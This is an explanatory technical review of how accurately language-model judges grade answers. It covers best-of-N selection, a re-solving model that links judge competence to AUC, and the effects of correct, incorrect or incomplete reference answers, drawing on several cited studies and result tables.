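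### Choosing the best of several answers

The distinction matters when a developer generates several answers to a prompt and has a judge pick one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate responses, which GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100. The reference scores measured general quality, not correctness, so the study is indirect evidence about factual grading.

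GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all responses (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Landesberg then subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, leaving only the differences between responses to the same prompt, and the correlation fell to 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores.

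Picking the response GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the possible gain in quality over the average random pick, where 100% means getting the best response every time. GPT-5 chose the best of four responses for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
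|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The overall correlation was too high for every judge, but it ranked them in the same order as the gain did. The within-prompt correlation swapped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. With only five judges, the matching order could be luck. Still, the overall correlation seems more misleading for deciding whether a judge is good enough than for choosing between judges on the same data.

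Ties explain part of GPT-5's poor result in the main test. It used only about 20 different scores, and two responses to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time. The top score was almost always shared, so the final choice was partly random. Landesberg argues that the coarse scale doesn't fully explain the result, because rounding the scores to 20 levels changed almost nothing. But this is weak evidence, since the scores already had about 20 levels.

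Asking GPT-5 which of two responses was better, instead of having it score each separately, reduced ties from 60% to 4% on 7,000 pairs and raised the share of the possible gain from 21% to 61%. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, GPT-5 almost always chose one response, and 78.5% of those choices were right. Much of the information missing from the separate scores was therefore available to the judge. The task was somewhat easier because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response.

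The remedy did not help when judges compared all four responses to a prompt. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12% of the possible gain by comparing every pair of responses and 26% by scoring each response separately. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 achieved 69% and 80% respectively. Pairwise comparison also used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5's 80% is so far from its 21% in the main test that the two settings are clearly not comparable, and 40 prompts are too few to show which method is better.

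Recalibrating the scores doesn't help either. Landesberg adjusted the five judges' scores to fit the reference scores without changing their order. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the gain from choosing the top response barely changed. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, found a similar mismatch when nine models judged their own answers. They had each model answer a question up to 30 times and used its confidence in each answer to weight a vote. The best-calibrated method, asking the model for a plain yes or no, was the least useful. It put the correct answer ahead in 52% of same-question pairs and reduced the number of answers needed by 10%. Using the probability the model assigned to "yes" was less well calibrated, but it put the correct answer ahead in 62% of pairs and reduced the number of answers needed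 by 46%.

Landesberg's mathematics appendix is closer to grading answers as right or wrong. It uses 512 problems, each with 32 candidate answers labelled correct or incorrect. The correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems, a smaller gap than in the main test. Only 30% of the variation in correctness was between problems, so a judge had less to gain from recognising the easy ones. Choosing answers by the judge's scores still achieved only 30% of the possible gain. A small gap between the overall and within-problem correlations means that difficulty has not inflated the result much, but the judge may still be weak.

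A high within-question figure also doesn't guarantee that a judge can separate responses of similar quality. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each set in the main test, the judge's share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 67%, although its ability to separate the original four responses had not changed.

### When the marginal figure is the right one

The marginal AUC suits decisions that compare answers to different questions. For example, a developer may want to withhold the answers most likely to be wrong or send them to a human, and identifying hard questions helps with that. In the two-question example, declining to answer the hard question would raise the accuracy of the answers given from 50% to 90%, even though the score has a within-question AUC of 0.50. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that when models answered "I don't know" of their own accord, the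 question usually had a very low probe score.

Difficulty can also guide how much computing to use on a question. Zhou and colleagues used certainty in the first 1,000 tokens of each response to decide how many responses to generate, up to 256 per question. This reduced generated tokens by 82% and lowered accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points.

Landesberg also considers overall agreement appropriate for comparing whole systems, where the aim is to measure average quality over many prompts rather than to choose one response. But when the systems answer the same questions, any part of the score that depends only on the question cancels out of the comparison. The judge in the two-question example would give every system the same average mark, however many answers each got right, even though its marginal AUC was 0.90. The same cancellation occurs when SkillOpt compares two versions of its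 instructions on one set of questions. A developer comparing systems should also check that the judge's average marks rank them in the same order as an answer key does.

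## Why would grading depend on being able to solve the question?

Without an answer key or another source of information, a judge has to rely on its own ability to solve the question. This idea is the basis of Chen and colleagues' formula for the effect of question difficulty. In their re-solving model, the judge accepts a candidate answer only if it matches the judge's own.

### The re-solving model

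Call the correct answer a*, the candidate answer a and the judge's own answer â. The model makes three assumptions:

- The judge reaches the correct answer with probability c, its competence, so Pr(â = a*) = c. Its own answer does not depend on which candidate answer it is grading.
- When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to have reached any of the k − 1 wrong answers, so each of them has probability (1 − c)/(k − 1).
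- The judge gives a score of 1 if â = a and 0 otherwise.

If the candidate answer is correct, the judge accepts it whenever its own answer is also correct, so TPR = c. If the candidate answer is wrong, the judge accepts it only by making the same mistake, so FPR = (1 − c)/(k − 1). The AUC of a yes/no verdict is ½ (1 + TPR − FPR), which gives

AUC = ½ [1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)] = ½ + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1))

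A judge that solves 60% of questions with five options accepts 60 out of 100 correct answers. When the candidate's answer is wrong, the judge makes a mistake 40% of the time and chooses the same wrong option in a quarter of those cases, so it accepts 10 out of 100 wrong answers. Its AUC is (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75, matching the formula.

The AUC is above 0.5 only if the judge's competence, c, is greater than 1/k, the competence of random guessing. A judge with c equal to 1/k accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often, and a judge with a lower c accepts incorrect answers more often than correct ones.

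With free-text answers, k is practically unlimited and the formula approaches (1 + c)/2. Two independent mistakes almost never produce the same text, so the judge accepts hardly any wrong answers, and any competence above zero helps it tell right answers from wrong ones.

The approach goes back to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which estimated how often the people compiling patient records made errors when nobody knew the patients' true responses. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) describes a simple version for crowd workers, with the same assumption that errors fall evenly on the wrong labels. Researchers also apply the Dawid–Skene model to panels of LLM judges, where, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes, it assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the true label. Chen and colleagues add an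 explanation of where the errors come from. If the judge makes them while solving the question, a developer can measure c by having the judge answer the questions itself.

### Subject or answer format?

Sonnet solved 26.7% of the five-option mathematics questions and 56.7% of the free-text factual questions. The formula then predicts an AUC of 0.542 for mathematics and 0.783 for factual questions. The two sets differ in both Sonnet's competence and the number of possible answers, so the table keeps each competence fixed and changes only the format.

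| Questions | Competence | Predicted AUC with five options | Predicted AUC with free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.633 |
| Factual | 0.567 | 0.729 | 0.783 |

The predicted gap between the two sets is 0.24. It would be 0.15 if both used free text and 0.19 if both had five options, so 0.05 to 0.09 of the gap may come from the answer format rather than the subject.

That estimate assumes that Sonnet would solve the same share of questions in either format, which is doubtful because answer options allow lucky guesses. Test designers have long corrected for guessing by subtracting W/(k − 1) from the number of right answers, where W is the number of wrong answers and k is the number of options. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (Frary, 1988) explains the reasoning. Applied to c, the share of questions solved, the correction gives c − (1 − c)/(k − 1), which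 is the term inside the AUC formula. The predicted AUC is therefore (1 + s)/2, where s is the guess-corrected score.

For mathematics, the corrected score is only about 8%. If Sonnet knew the answers to 8% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest, it would solve 8% of all the questions in free text. Its predicted AUC would then be 0.54, the same as with answer options, and the format would explain none of the gap.

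Frary warns against treating a corrected score as a fill-in test score, because people also gain from ruling out some options and recognising answers they could not have produced. If Sonnet gains in the same ways, removing the options would lower its predicted AUC. But if the options were written to mislead, removing them could raise it. The format may matter, but finding out how much would require measuring the judge's competence on the same questions in both formats.

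### Why the formula gives an upper limit

Chen and colleagues treat the formula as an upper limit because real judges are less tidy than the one in the model. One reason is random variation in the scores. If q is the probability that this noise leaves a score of 1 above a score of 0, then

noisy AUC − ½ = (2q − 1) × (AUC − ½)

If the noise reverses the order 20% of the time, q is 0.8 and the judge keeps 60% of its advantage over chance, so an AUC of 0.783 would fall to 0.670. This kind of noise can't lower an AUC from above 0.5 to below it.

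Shared mistakes also lower the AUC. The judge and the answering model may choose the same wrong option more often than they would if their errors were spread evenly, for instance because they were trained on similar data. The AUC is ½ (1 + c − ρ), where ρ, the shared-error rate, is the probability that the judge's own answer matches a wrong candidate answer.

Competence above the chance floor is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a judge solves 40% of questions with four options, where the floor is 25%. If its errors are evenly spread, ρ is 0.2 and the AUC is 0.60. If ρ is 0.4, the AUC is 0.50 and the judge has no signal, even though it still solves 40% of the questions. Competence above the floor is necessary only if shared errors are at least as common as they would be under an even spread. Two models with very different tendencies might make the same error less often than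 that, and then a judge slightly below the floor could still have some signal.

A judge can also exceed the limit in a way that Chen and colleagues do not discuss. Their formula assumes a yes/no verdict based on one attempt at the question. On a question with seven options, a judge might reach the correct answer in 40% of attempts and each of the six wrong answers in 10%. A verdict from one attempt would then have an AUC of 0.65. But if the judge tried many times and scored each candidate answer by the share of attempts that reached it, correct answers would score about 0.4 and wrong ones about 0.1, for an AUC of 1.

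A judge that gives marks from 1 to 10 could get some of this benefit in a single attempt, by giving higher marks to answers it considers more likely. However, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) points out that a standard judge reports only its most probable score, which hides how likely it considered the other scores and causes ties. Repeated attempts add nothing if the judge reaches the same answer every time. The chance floor also still applies to them if errors are evenly spread, because a judge below it reaches each wrong answer more often than the correct one.

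### The five-row test

Chen and colleagues compared the predicted limit with the observed AUC for two judges, Sonnet and Haiku.

| Questions | Judge | Competence | Predicted limit | Observed AUC | Type of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (five options) | Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 | Within-question |
| Factual (free text) | Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 | Within-question |
| Factual (free text) | Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 | Within-question |
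| GPQA-Diamond (four options) | Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 | Marginal |
| GPQA-Diamond (four options) | Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 | Marginal |

Four of the five AUCs are below the limit, but some only slightly. The competence figures for mathematics and factual questions match 8, 17 and 19 correct answers out of 30, which suggests that Chen and colleagues measured them on about 30 questions. If so, the standard error of Sonnet's competence on factual questions is about 0.09. The predicted limit would then have a standard error of about 0.045, and the observed AUC is only 0.048 below that limit. Sonnet's 26.7% on mathematics would also be within one standard error of the 20% expected from guessing.

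The model that solved more of the questions was not the better judge of the answers. Haiku solved more of the factual questions than Sonnet but had a lower AUC on them, while on GPQA-Diamond it solved fewer but had a higher AUC. Haiku also wrote the answers being graded, so making the same mistakes as a judge may have lowered its AUC on the factual questions, but that can't explain its higher AUC on GPQA-Diamond.

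That result is the only one that exceeds its limit, at 0.794 against 0.694. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the GPQA-Diamond figure is a marginal AUC, which question difficulty can inflate. But in the re-solving model, difficulty adds at most about 0.03 on this set, so it can explain the excess of 0.10 only if Haiku's marks also reflected how hard the questions looked.

The other explanation is that Haiku is more competent when grading than when answering alone, because the candidate answer and its reasoning help it solve the question. Chen and colleagues write that a grading competence of 0.66 would be enough to remove the violation. But by their formula, a competence of 0.66 gives a limit of only 0.773, and a limit of 0.794 requires a competence of 0.691. That is 15 percentage points above the measured 54%, but it isn't implausible. Haiku got 71% of these questions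 right as the answering model with instructions from SkillOpt, so the 54% probably understates what it can do.

### Can the model be wrong?

Chen and colleagues count an AUC below the upper limit as support for the theory, but they say an AUC above it does not falsify the theory, because difficulty or underestimated competence could be responsible. Both explanations are reasonable, but together they make the limit very hard to refute. If an AUC above the limit can always be explained away, an AUC below it is weak evidence for the theory.

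The four judges from other developers show the same problem. The formula gives twelve limits from their published competence figures, and the marginal AUC exceeds the limit in four cases. On factual questions, Qwen-7B had an AUC of 0.77 against a limit of 0.665, and DeepSeek-8B had 0.75 against 0.675. Question difficulty could account for both, since it added 0.12 or more to the factual AUCs in the main analysis. Qwen-7B's excess on GPQA-Diamond, 0.55 against 0.51, could be chance. MiMo-7B's result on mathematics, 0.57 against 0.44, is harder to dismiss. Its competence of 11% is below the chance floor, where the model predicts an AUC below 0.5, but unfinished attempts probably lowered that figure.

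Chen and colleagues call the model falsifiable because it predicts that the within-question AUC will fall to chance (0.5) as competence approaches 1/k. Careful measurements showing a judge with competence near 1/k and an AUC well above 0.5 would be strong evidence against it. The mathematics set is the main test so far, and Sonnet's AUC near 0.5 there fits the prediction. But that result could also have other explanations, such as Sonnet overlooking the rule that only the strongest true statement counts.

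The two error rates test the model more strictly than the AUC does, because the model predicts each one separately. It predicts that a judge will accept correct answers only as often as it can solve the questions, and that it will reject nearly all wrong free-text answers.

### Do judges re-solve the question?

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates for 15 models, each of which judged answers from all 15. The questions covered mathematics, academic knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. The judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

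Some of the results fit the re-solving model. Better solvers were generally better judges, and judges accepted correct answers more often on easier problems. In individual cases, the judges tended to write their own solution and compare it with the candidate's. Zhou, Xu and colleagues had a language model check the judges' solutions for mistakes. On hard problems, it found mistakes in 39.1% of the cases where a judge had rejected a correct answer. Re-solving therefore explains a large share of the wrong rejections, though apparently not most of them.

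The two error rates fit this explanation less well. Most judges, including weak solvers, accepted more than 70% of correct answers from nearly every answering model. The share of wrong answers that judges rejected depended heavily on which model wrote them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

Neither c nor k can produce that drop. The shared-error rate could, but only if Qwen2.5-72B's own solutions matched 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues give a more believable explanation, which is that weak models make visible errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models build a consistent argument on an early mistake. A judge may accept such an argument without reaching the same answer independently.

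In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) recorded, for each question, whether each of 11 judges could solve it and whether the judge correctly graded another model's answer to it. They then correlated the two, controlling for whether the other model's answer was right. Under the re-solving model this correlation should be substantial, because a judge that can't solve a free-text question would reject every correct answer to it. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and it never reached 0.5.

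The correlation between solving a question and grading it correctly may be weak partly because judges solved and graded in separate runs, and a judge that solves a question in one run may fail in the next. But when Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from a range of 0.13 to 0.29 to a range of 0.41 to 0.59. Part of that increase is automatic, since judges were now comparing candidate answers with the same answer used to measure whether they could solve the question. Still, if they had already been comparing candidate answers with their own, the instruction to use the reference should have raised the correlation less.

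On MMLU-Pro, using their own answers as references helped judges only if they solved more than about half of the questions. Judges that solved fewer graded better without them, presumably because a wrong reference makes a judge reject correct answers.

The model also assumes that the candidate answer does not influence the judge's own solution. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested judges with and without access to the answering model's reasoning. One of their datasets was Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with free-text answers. The answering model, Qwen3-8B, got only 23.2% of these questions right. The table shows the share of answers that three judges accepted, calculated from the published results.

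| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Correct answers accepted, answer only | Correct answers accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 61% | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

A judge that compared each free-text answer with its own would accept very few wrong ones, unless it made the same mistakes. GLM-4-32B accepted most wrong answers even without the reasoning, so it seems to have accepted anything plausible. It accepted even more with the reasoning.

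The reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 stricter with all answers. Most of the answers were wrong, so its raw agreement with the truth rose from 76% to 84%, but its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.74. DeepSeek-V3.1's balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 0.73 to 0.76.

These three studies suggest that judges sometimes solve the question and otherwise go by how convincing the answer is. If so, the formula is a useful guide to what a judge can gain from its own knowledge, but it poorly describes how the judge will treat a particular answer.

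### When the judge has something else to go on

Chen and colleagues limit the re-solving model to questions with a single correct answer, graded without a rubric (a list of marking criteria) or outside evidence. A rubric supplies a standard that the judge would otherwise have to work out. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) measures the spread of judges' marks across different writers' answers, with and without the rubric and the official answer. On a mathematics question and a civics question that judges could work out themselves, the spread without both was 108% and 102% of the original. On questions that judges could check only against the official answer, it fell to between 30% and 36%. The re-solving model would predict this result. However, the comparison covers only a few questions, and a wide spread of marks doesn't guarantee that the marks are right.

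Outside evidence can also replace missing knowledge. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that use tools, lists ways to gather it, including searching for facts, querying tables and testing whether an answer works in practice. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let a judge search the web only when it is unsure of its first verdict. The judge then reads the results and tries again, and if it is still unsure, it gives no verdict. With a permitted error rate of 20%, Qwen3-14B settled about 45% of cases on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA without searching. For the remaining cases, c measured without web access is the wrong value for the formula.

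Sometimes a judge can reject an answer by finding one local error, such as a wrong unit or an invalid step, without solving the whole question. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a step-by-step method that let a deliberately weak model reject many wrong proofs it had missed as a plain judge. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model underestimates judges in such cases. This may also apply to some of their own experiments, in which the judge received the answering model's full reasoning and so had steps to check.

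Developers can also tell a judge not to re-solve the question. *AgentV-RL* (2026) uses a grading prompt that instructs the judge to check the given solution step by step without producing a new one, apart from a single small derivation where necessary. How well this works depends on what is wrong with the solution. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges accepted between 78% and 99% of worked solutions that were missing a required step. The largest judge detected an invented fact in 29.3% of cases but a missing step in only 4.7%. An invented fact appears in the solution, but to detect a missing step the judge must reconstruct the argument. The result doesn't show that these judges never re-solved the questions, because a judge that did so and compared only final answers could also overlook a missing step.

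## Can an answer key replace the judge's own knowledge?

A judge that can't solve a question may still grade responses to it well if given the answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having judges grade the same responses with and without a reference answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The other 40 questions, on mathematics and reasoning, came from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three annotators labelled each response correct or incorrect, and the analysis leaves out the 14% on which they reached no clear verdict.

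Five of the six models then acted as judges, with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human-written reference. In the pairwise version of the task, a judge had to pick the correct response from a pair in which exactly one was correct. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and conflicting choices counted as a tie. The table shows kappa with the human labels, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

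| Judge | Judge's own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
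| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

When GPT-4o relied on its own answer, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. Ignoring ties, that means it judged roughly 93% and 58% of pairs correctly, where chance is 50%. With the human reference, its kappa on the questions it had not answered correctly rose to 0.83. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already reported that models could judge accurately with a reference even when their own answer had been wrong.

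With the human reference, Llama 3.3 70B judged responses to questions it couldn't answer almost as well as responses to those it could, but the two weakest judges still did clearly worse on questions they couldn't answer. These references are long worked answers, so comparing a response with one probably takes some understanding of the subject.

A small judge with a key can also beat a larger one without it. In grading single responses, Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.63 when given the human reference, while GPT-4o had 0.47 with no reference. Every judge with the human reference did better than any judge without one. GPT-4o, the best solver, answered about 70% of the questions correctly and Llama 3.3 70B about 54%, but Llama had the higher kappa when both were given the human reference, 0.78 against 0.68.

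Part of this benefit comes from the test's design. The annotators had the same human-written references as the judge and were told to grade by them even if they found an error. Their labels therefore record agreement with the reference, which is also what a judge given that reference assesses. This matters less than it would with a carelessly prepared key, because the references had gone through several rounds of checking.

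In the single-response results, GPT-4o with the human reference had a kappa of 0.81 on questions it couldn't answer and only 0.59 on those it could. This gap comes from kappa itself, which falls when one label dominates. Most of the other models were probably right where GPT-4o was right. F1, another measure of agreement, is almost the same for both groups of questions, at 0.84 and 0.86. The pairwise results don't have this problem because every pair contains one correct and one incorrect response.

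### Newer judges

These judges all date from 2024, and a stronger model might know enough to judge without an answer key. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open models on 755 questions about solar cells that use perovskite crystals to absorb light. A program computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 records of experimental devices. Qwen3-14B answered every question in six set-ups, which ranged from memory alone to searching papers and querying the database, and only 20.4% of its 4,530 answers were correct.

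The balanced accuracies in the table follow from the published error rates.

| Judge | Answer key | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 69.3% | 11.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 97.7% | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 58.9% | 45.7% | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 83.4% | 10.3% | 0.87 | 0.67 |
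| Qwen3-8B | No | 77.6% | 58.0% | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 92.7% | 17.0% | 0.88 | 0.62 |

Qwen3-8B with the answer key did better than Opus 5.5 without it, which matches the older result. Raw agreement doesn't show this difference. It was 85% for both, because most of the answers were wrong and Opus was better at rejecting wrong answers.

This is an extreme case because many of the questions ask for a median or a trend across hundreds of papers, which no model could be expected to remember. On comparisons between materials and on trends over time, Opus's kappa was at most 0.09 without the key, which is close to chance, and 0.90 and 0.92 with it. Giving Opus up to eight passages from the papers instead of the key barely helped, because a few passages can't confirm a statistic about the whole literature.

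Opus also did poorly on questions about a single paper, accepting 35% of wrong answers without the key and 30% with the passages. A paper on solar cells usually reports several devices, so a judge can't tell whether a plausible efficiency belongs to the right device.

The small judges' errors were large enough to reverse a comparison between systems. Without the answer key, both judges ranked the memory-only set-up first, although only 4.2% of its answers were correct. Opus ranked all six set-ups correctly when it had the key.

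### Are judges too lenient without a key?

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) found, in experiments covering three languages, that judges tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding the reference changed up to 85% of a judge's verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with a sample of human labels. The share of verdicts that change depends on the answers as well as the judge. A judge that accepts everything without a reference will change its verdict on every wrong answer once it has one, so more verdicts change when more of the answers are wrong.

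The solar-cell results fit this description best for the small judges. Without the key, Qwen3-8B accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Opus accepted only 11.1% of them and rejected 30.7% of the correct ones. Because wrong answers were far more common, most of Opus's errors were still wrong answers it accepted, and it slightly overestimated the overall accuracy, at 23.0% instead of 20.4%.

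Opus accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers that came from database queries, compared with 6% to 11% of those based on searching the papers, presumably because an exact figure from a database looks more trustworthy. Because it accepted so many wrong answers, Opus put the accuracy of the database set-up at 66.4% when it was 52.6%. Showing it the queries and their results cut the share of wrong answers it accepted to 26.0%, and giving it the answer key cut the share to 0.8%.

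Errors in the two directions can also cancel out, so a judge can estimate average accuracy well while misgrading many individual answers. When Opus had the passages and query results but no key, it estimated overall accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%, but rejected a third of the correct answers.

### From solving to comparing

In the re-solving model, the judge has to find the answer and then compare it with the candidate answer. A key removes the first step. Three quantities then determine how well the judge does:

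- g is the probability that the key is right for a given question.
- m is the probability that the judge accepts an answer equivalent to the key.
- f is the probability that it accepts an answer that differs from the key.

Suppose that wrong answers never happen to match a wrong key. The judge then accepts a correct answer with probability gm + (1 − g)f and a wrong one with probability f. The difference between the two is g(m − f), so for a yes/no verdict

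AUC = ½ [1 + g(m − f)]

The judge's competence, c, no longer appears. The key's accuracy has taken its place, together with the judge's ability to compare two answers.

On the solar-cell questions, where a program computed the key, g is close to 1. Opus 5.5 has an m of 0.977 and an f of 0.001, for an AUC of 0.99. Qwen3-8B has an m of 0.927 and an f of 0.170, for an AUC of 0.88. If the key were wrong for one question in ten, the AUCs would fall to 0.94 and 0.84. In this model, a good judge can't make up for a bad key, because g multiplies everything the judge contributes.

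The model also needs questions with a single correct answer, possibly worded in different ways. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that a reference helped on such questions but not on news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable. When judges looked for errors in a summary, giving them only a correct reference summary was no better than giving them nothing (balanced accuracy was 0.552, compared with 0.565). Giving them the article improved their precision, the share of their complaints that point to a real error, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. A judge that treats one acceptable summary as the key will object to harmless differences.

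### When the judge disagrees with the key

The formula assumes that m and f don't depend on what the judge believes. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct references with wrong ones. They used four sets of factual questions: NQ-Open, PopQA, SciQ (school science) and FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time.

In the random version, the new reference was the answer to a different question and matched the original only in type. For example, the reference for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. In the plausible version, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as that Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes. Each question had two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the new one. The judge was told to grade against whichever reference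 it had.

The table shows how often judges followed a randomly swapped reference.

| Judge | NQ-Open: accepts the matching answer | NQ-Open: rejects the original answer | SciQ: accepts the matching answer | SciQ: rejects the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 91.7% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3% | 74.1% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
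| Qwen3-30B | 50.6% | 88.7% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 98.2% | 83.6% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 96.2% | 70.7% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 92.6% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly three quarters of the NQ-Open answers that repeated the reference. Such rejections were more common when the new reference was a famous person and less common when the question was about a fact that changes quickly, which suggests that the strength of the judge's own belief matters.

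Changing the instructions only partly helped GPT-4o. Telling it to rely solely on the reference reduced the loss of accuracy on NQ-Open from 37 to 23 percentage points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss on SciQ from 49 to 66 points for random swaps but reduced it from 22 to 18 points for plausible ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all of them, the reasoning used the model's own knowledge to dispute the reference.

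Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists as models grow, and Qwen3-30B did lose more accuracy than Qwen3-4B on NQ-Open. But not every newer model has the weakness. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 also accepted nearly all the matching answers, but they wrongly accepted the original answer as well. The 4B version did so for 76% of the SciQ questions with a random swap.

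These numbers probably overstate the danger for ordinary tests. A real key is unlikely to name Bing Russell as the villain of *The Jungle Book*, and a judge that ignores such an error reaches the correct verdict. Plausible errors are closer to what a real key might contain, and with those GPT-4o accepted 71% of the answers that matched the key on NQ-Open and 61% on SciQ.

Resisting the key does damage when the key is right and the judge is wrong. In another part of the experiment, Lee and colleagues took the questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and graded once with that reference and once with the judge's answer in its place. Accuracy was almost the same, which is reassuring. Judges therefore seem to resist a key mainly when they are sure of the answer, which is less common on questions they get wrong. The gains from human references on questions that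 GPT-4o couldn't answer also support this.

### Keys that are wrong or incomplete

Krumdick and colleagues also gave their judges deliberately faulty references. The comparison covers questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, and the kappas are for all five judges together.

| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, which experts had confirmed as correct | 0.61 |
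| Reference for an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, then edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

A judge that always followed the edited references would have rejected nearly every response, giving a kappa of about 0. The judges did a little better, sometimes because they noticed the error and overruled the reference, but more often because they compared the two texts badly. The unrelated reference did no harm, presumably because it was obviously irrelevant. The small difference between the first two rows suggests that a model can write the answer key as long as people check it.

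Reference answers need checking even in well-known tests. GPT-4 wrote the 40 reference answers for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of them were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

A key can also be correct but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) examined EVOUNA, a collection of five systems' answers to trivia and search questions. People had labelled the answers using lists of accepted answers. Two annotators looked up the facts for 400 of them without seeing the lists. The paper estimates that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong.

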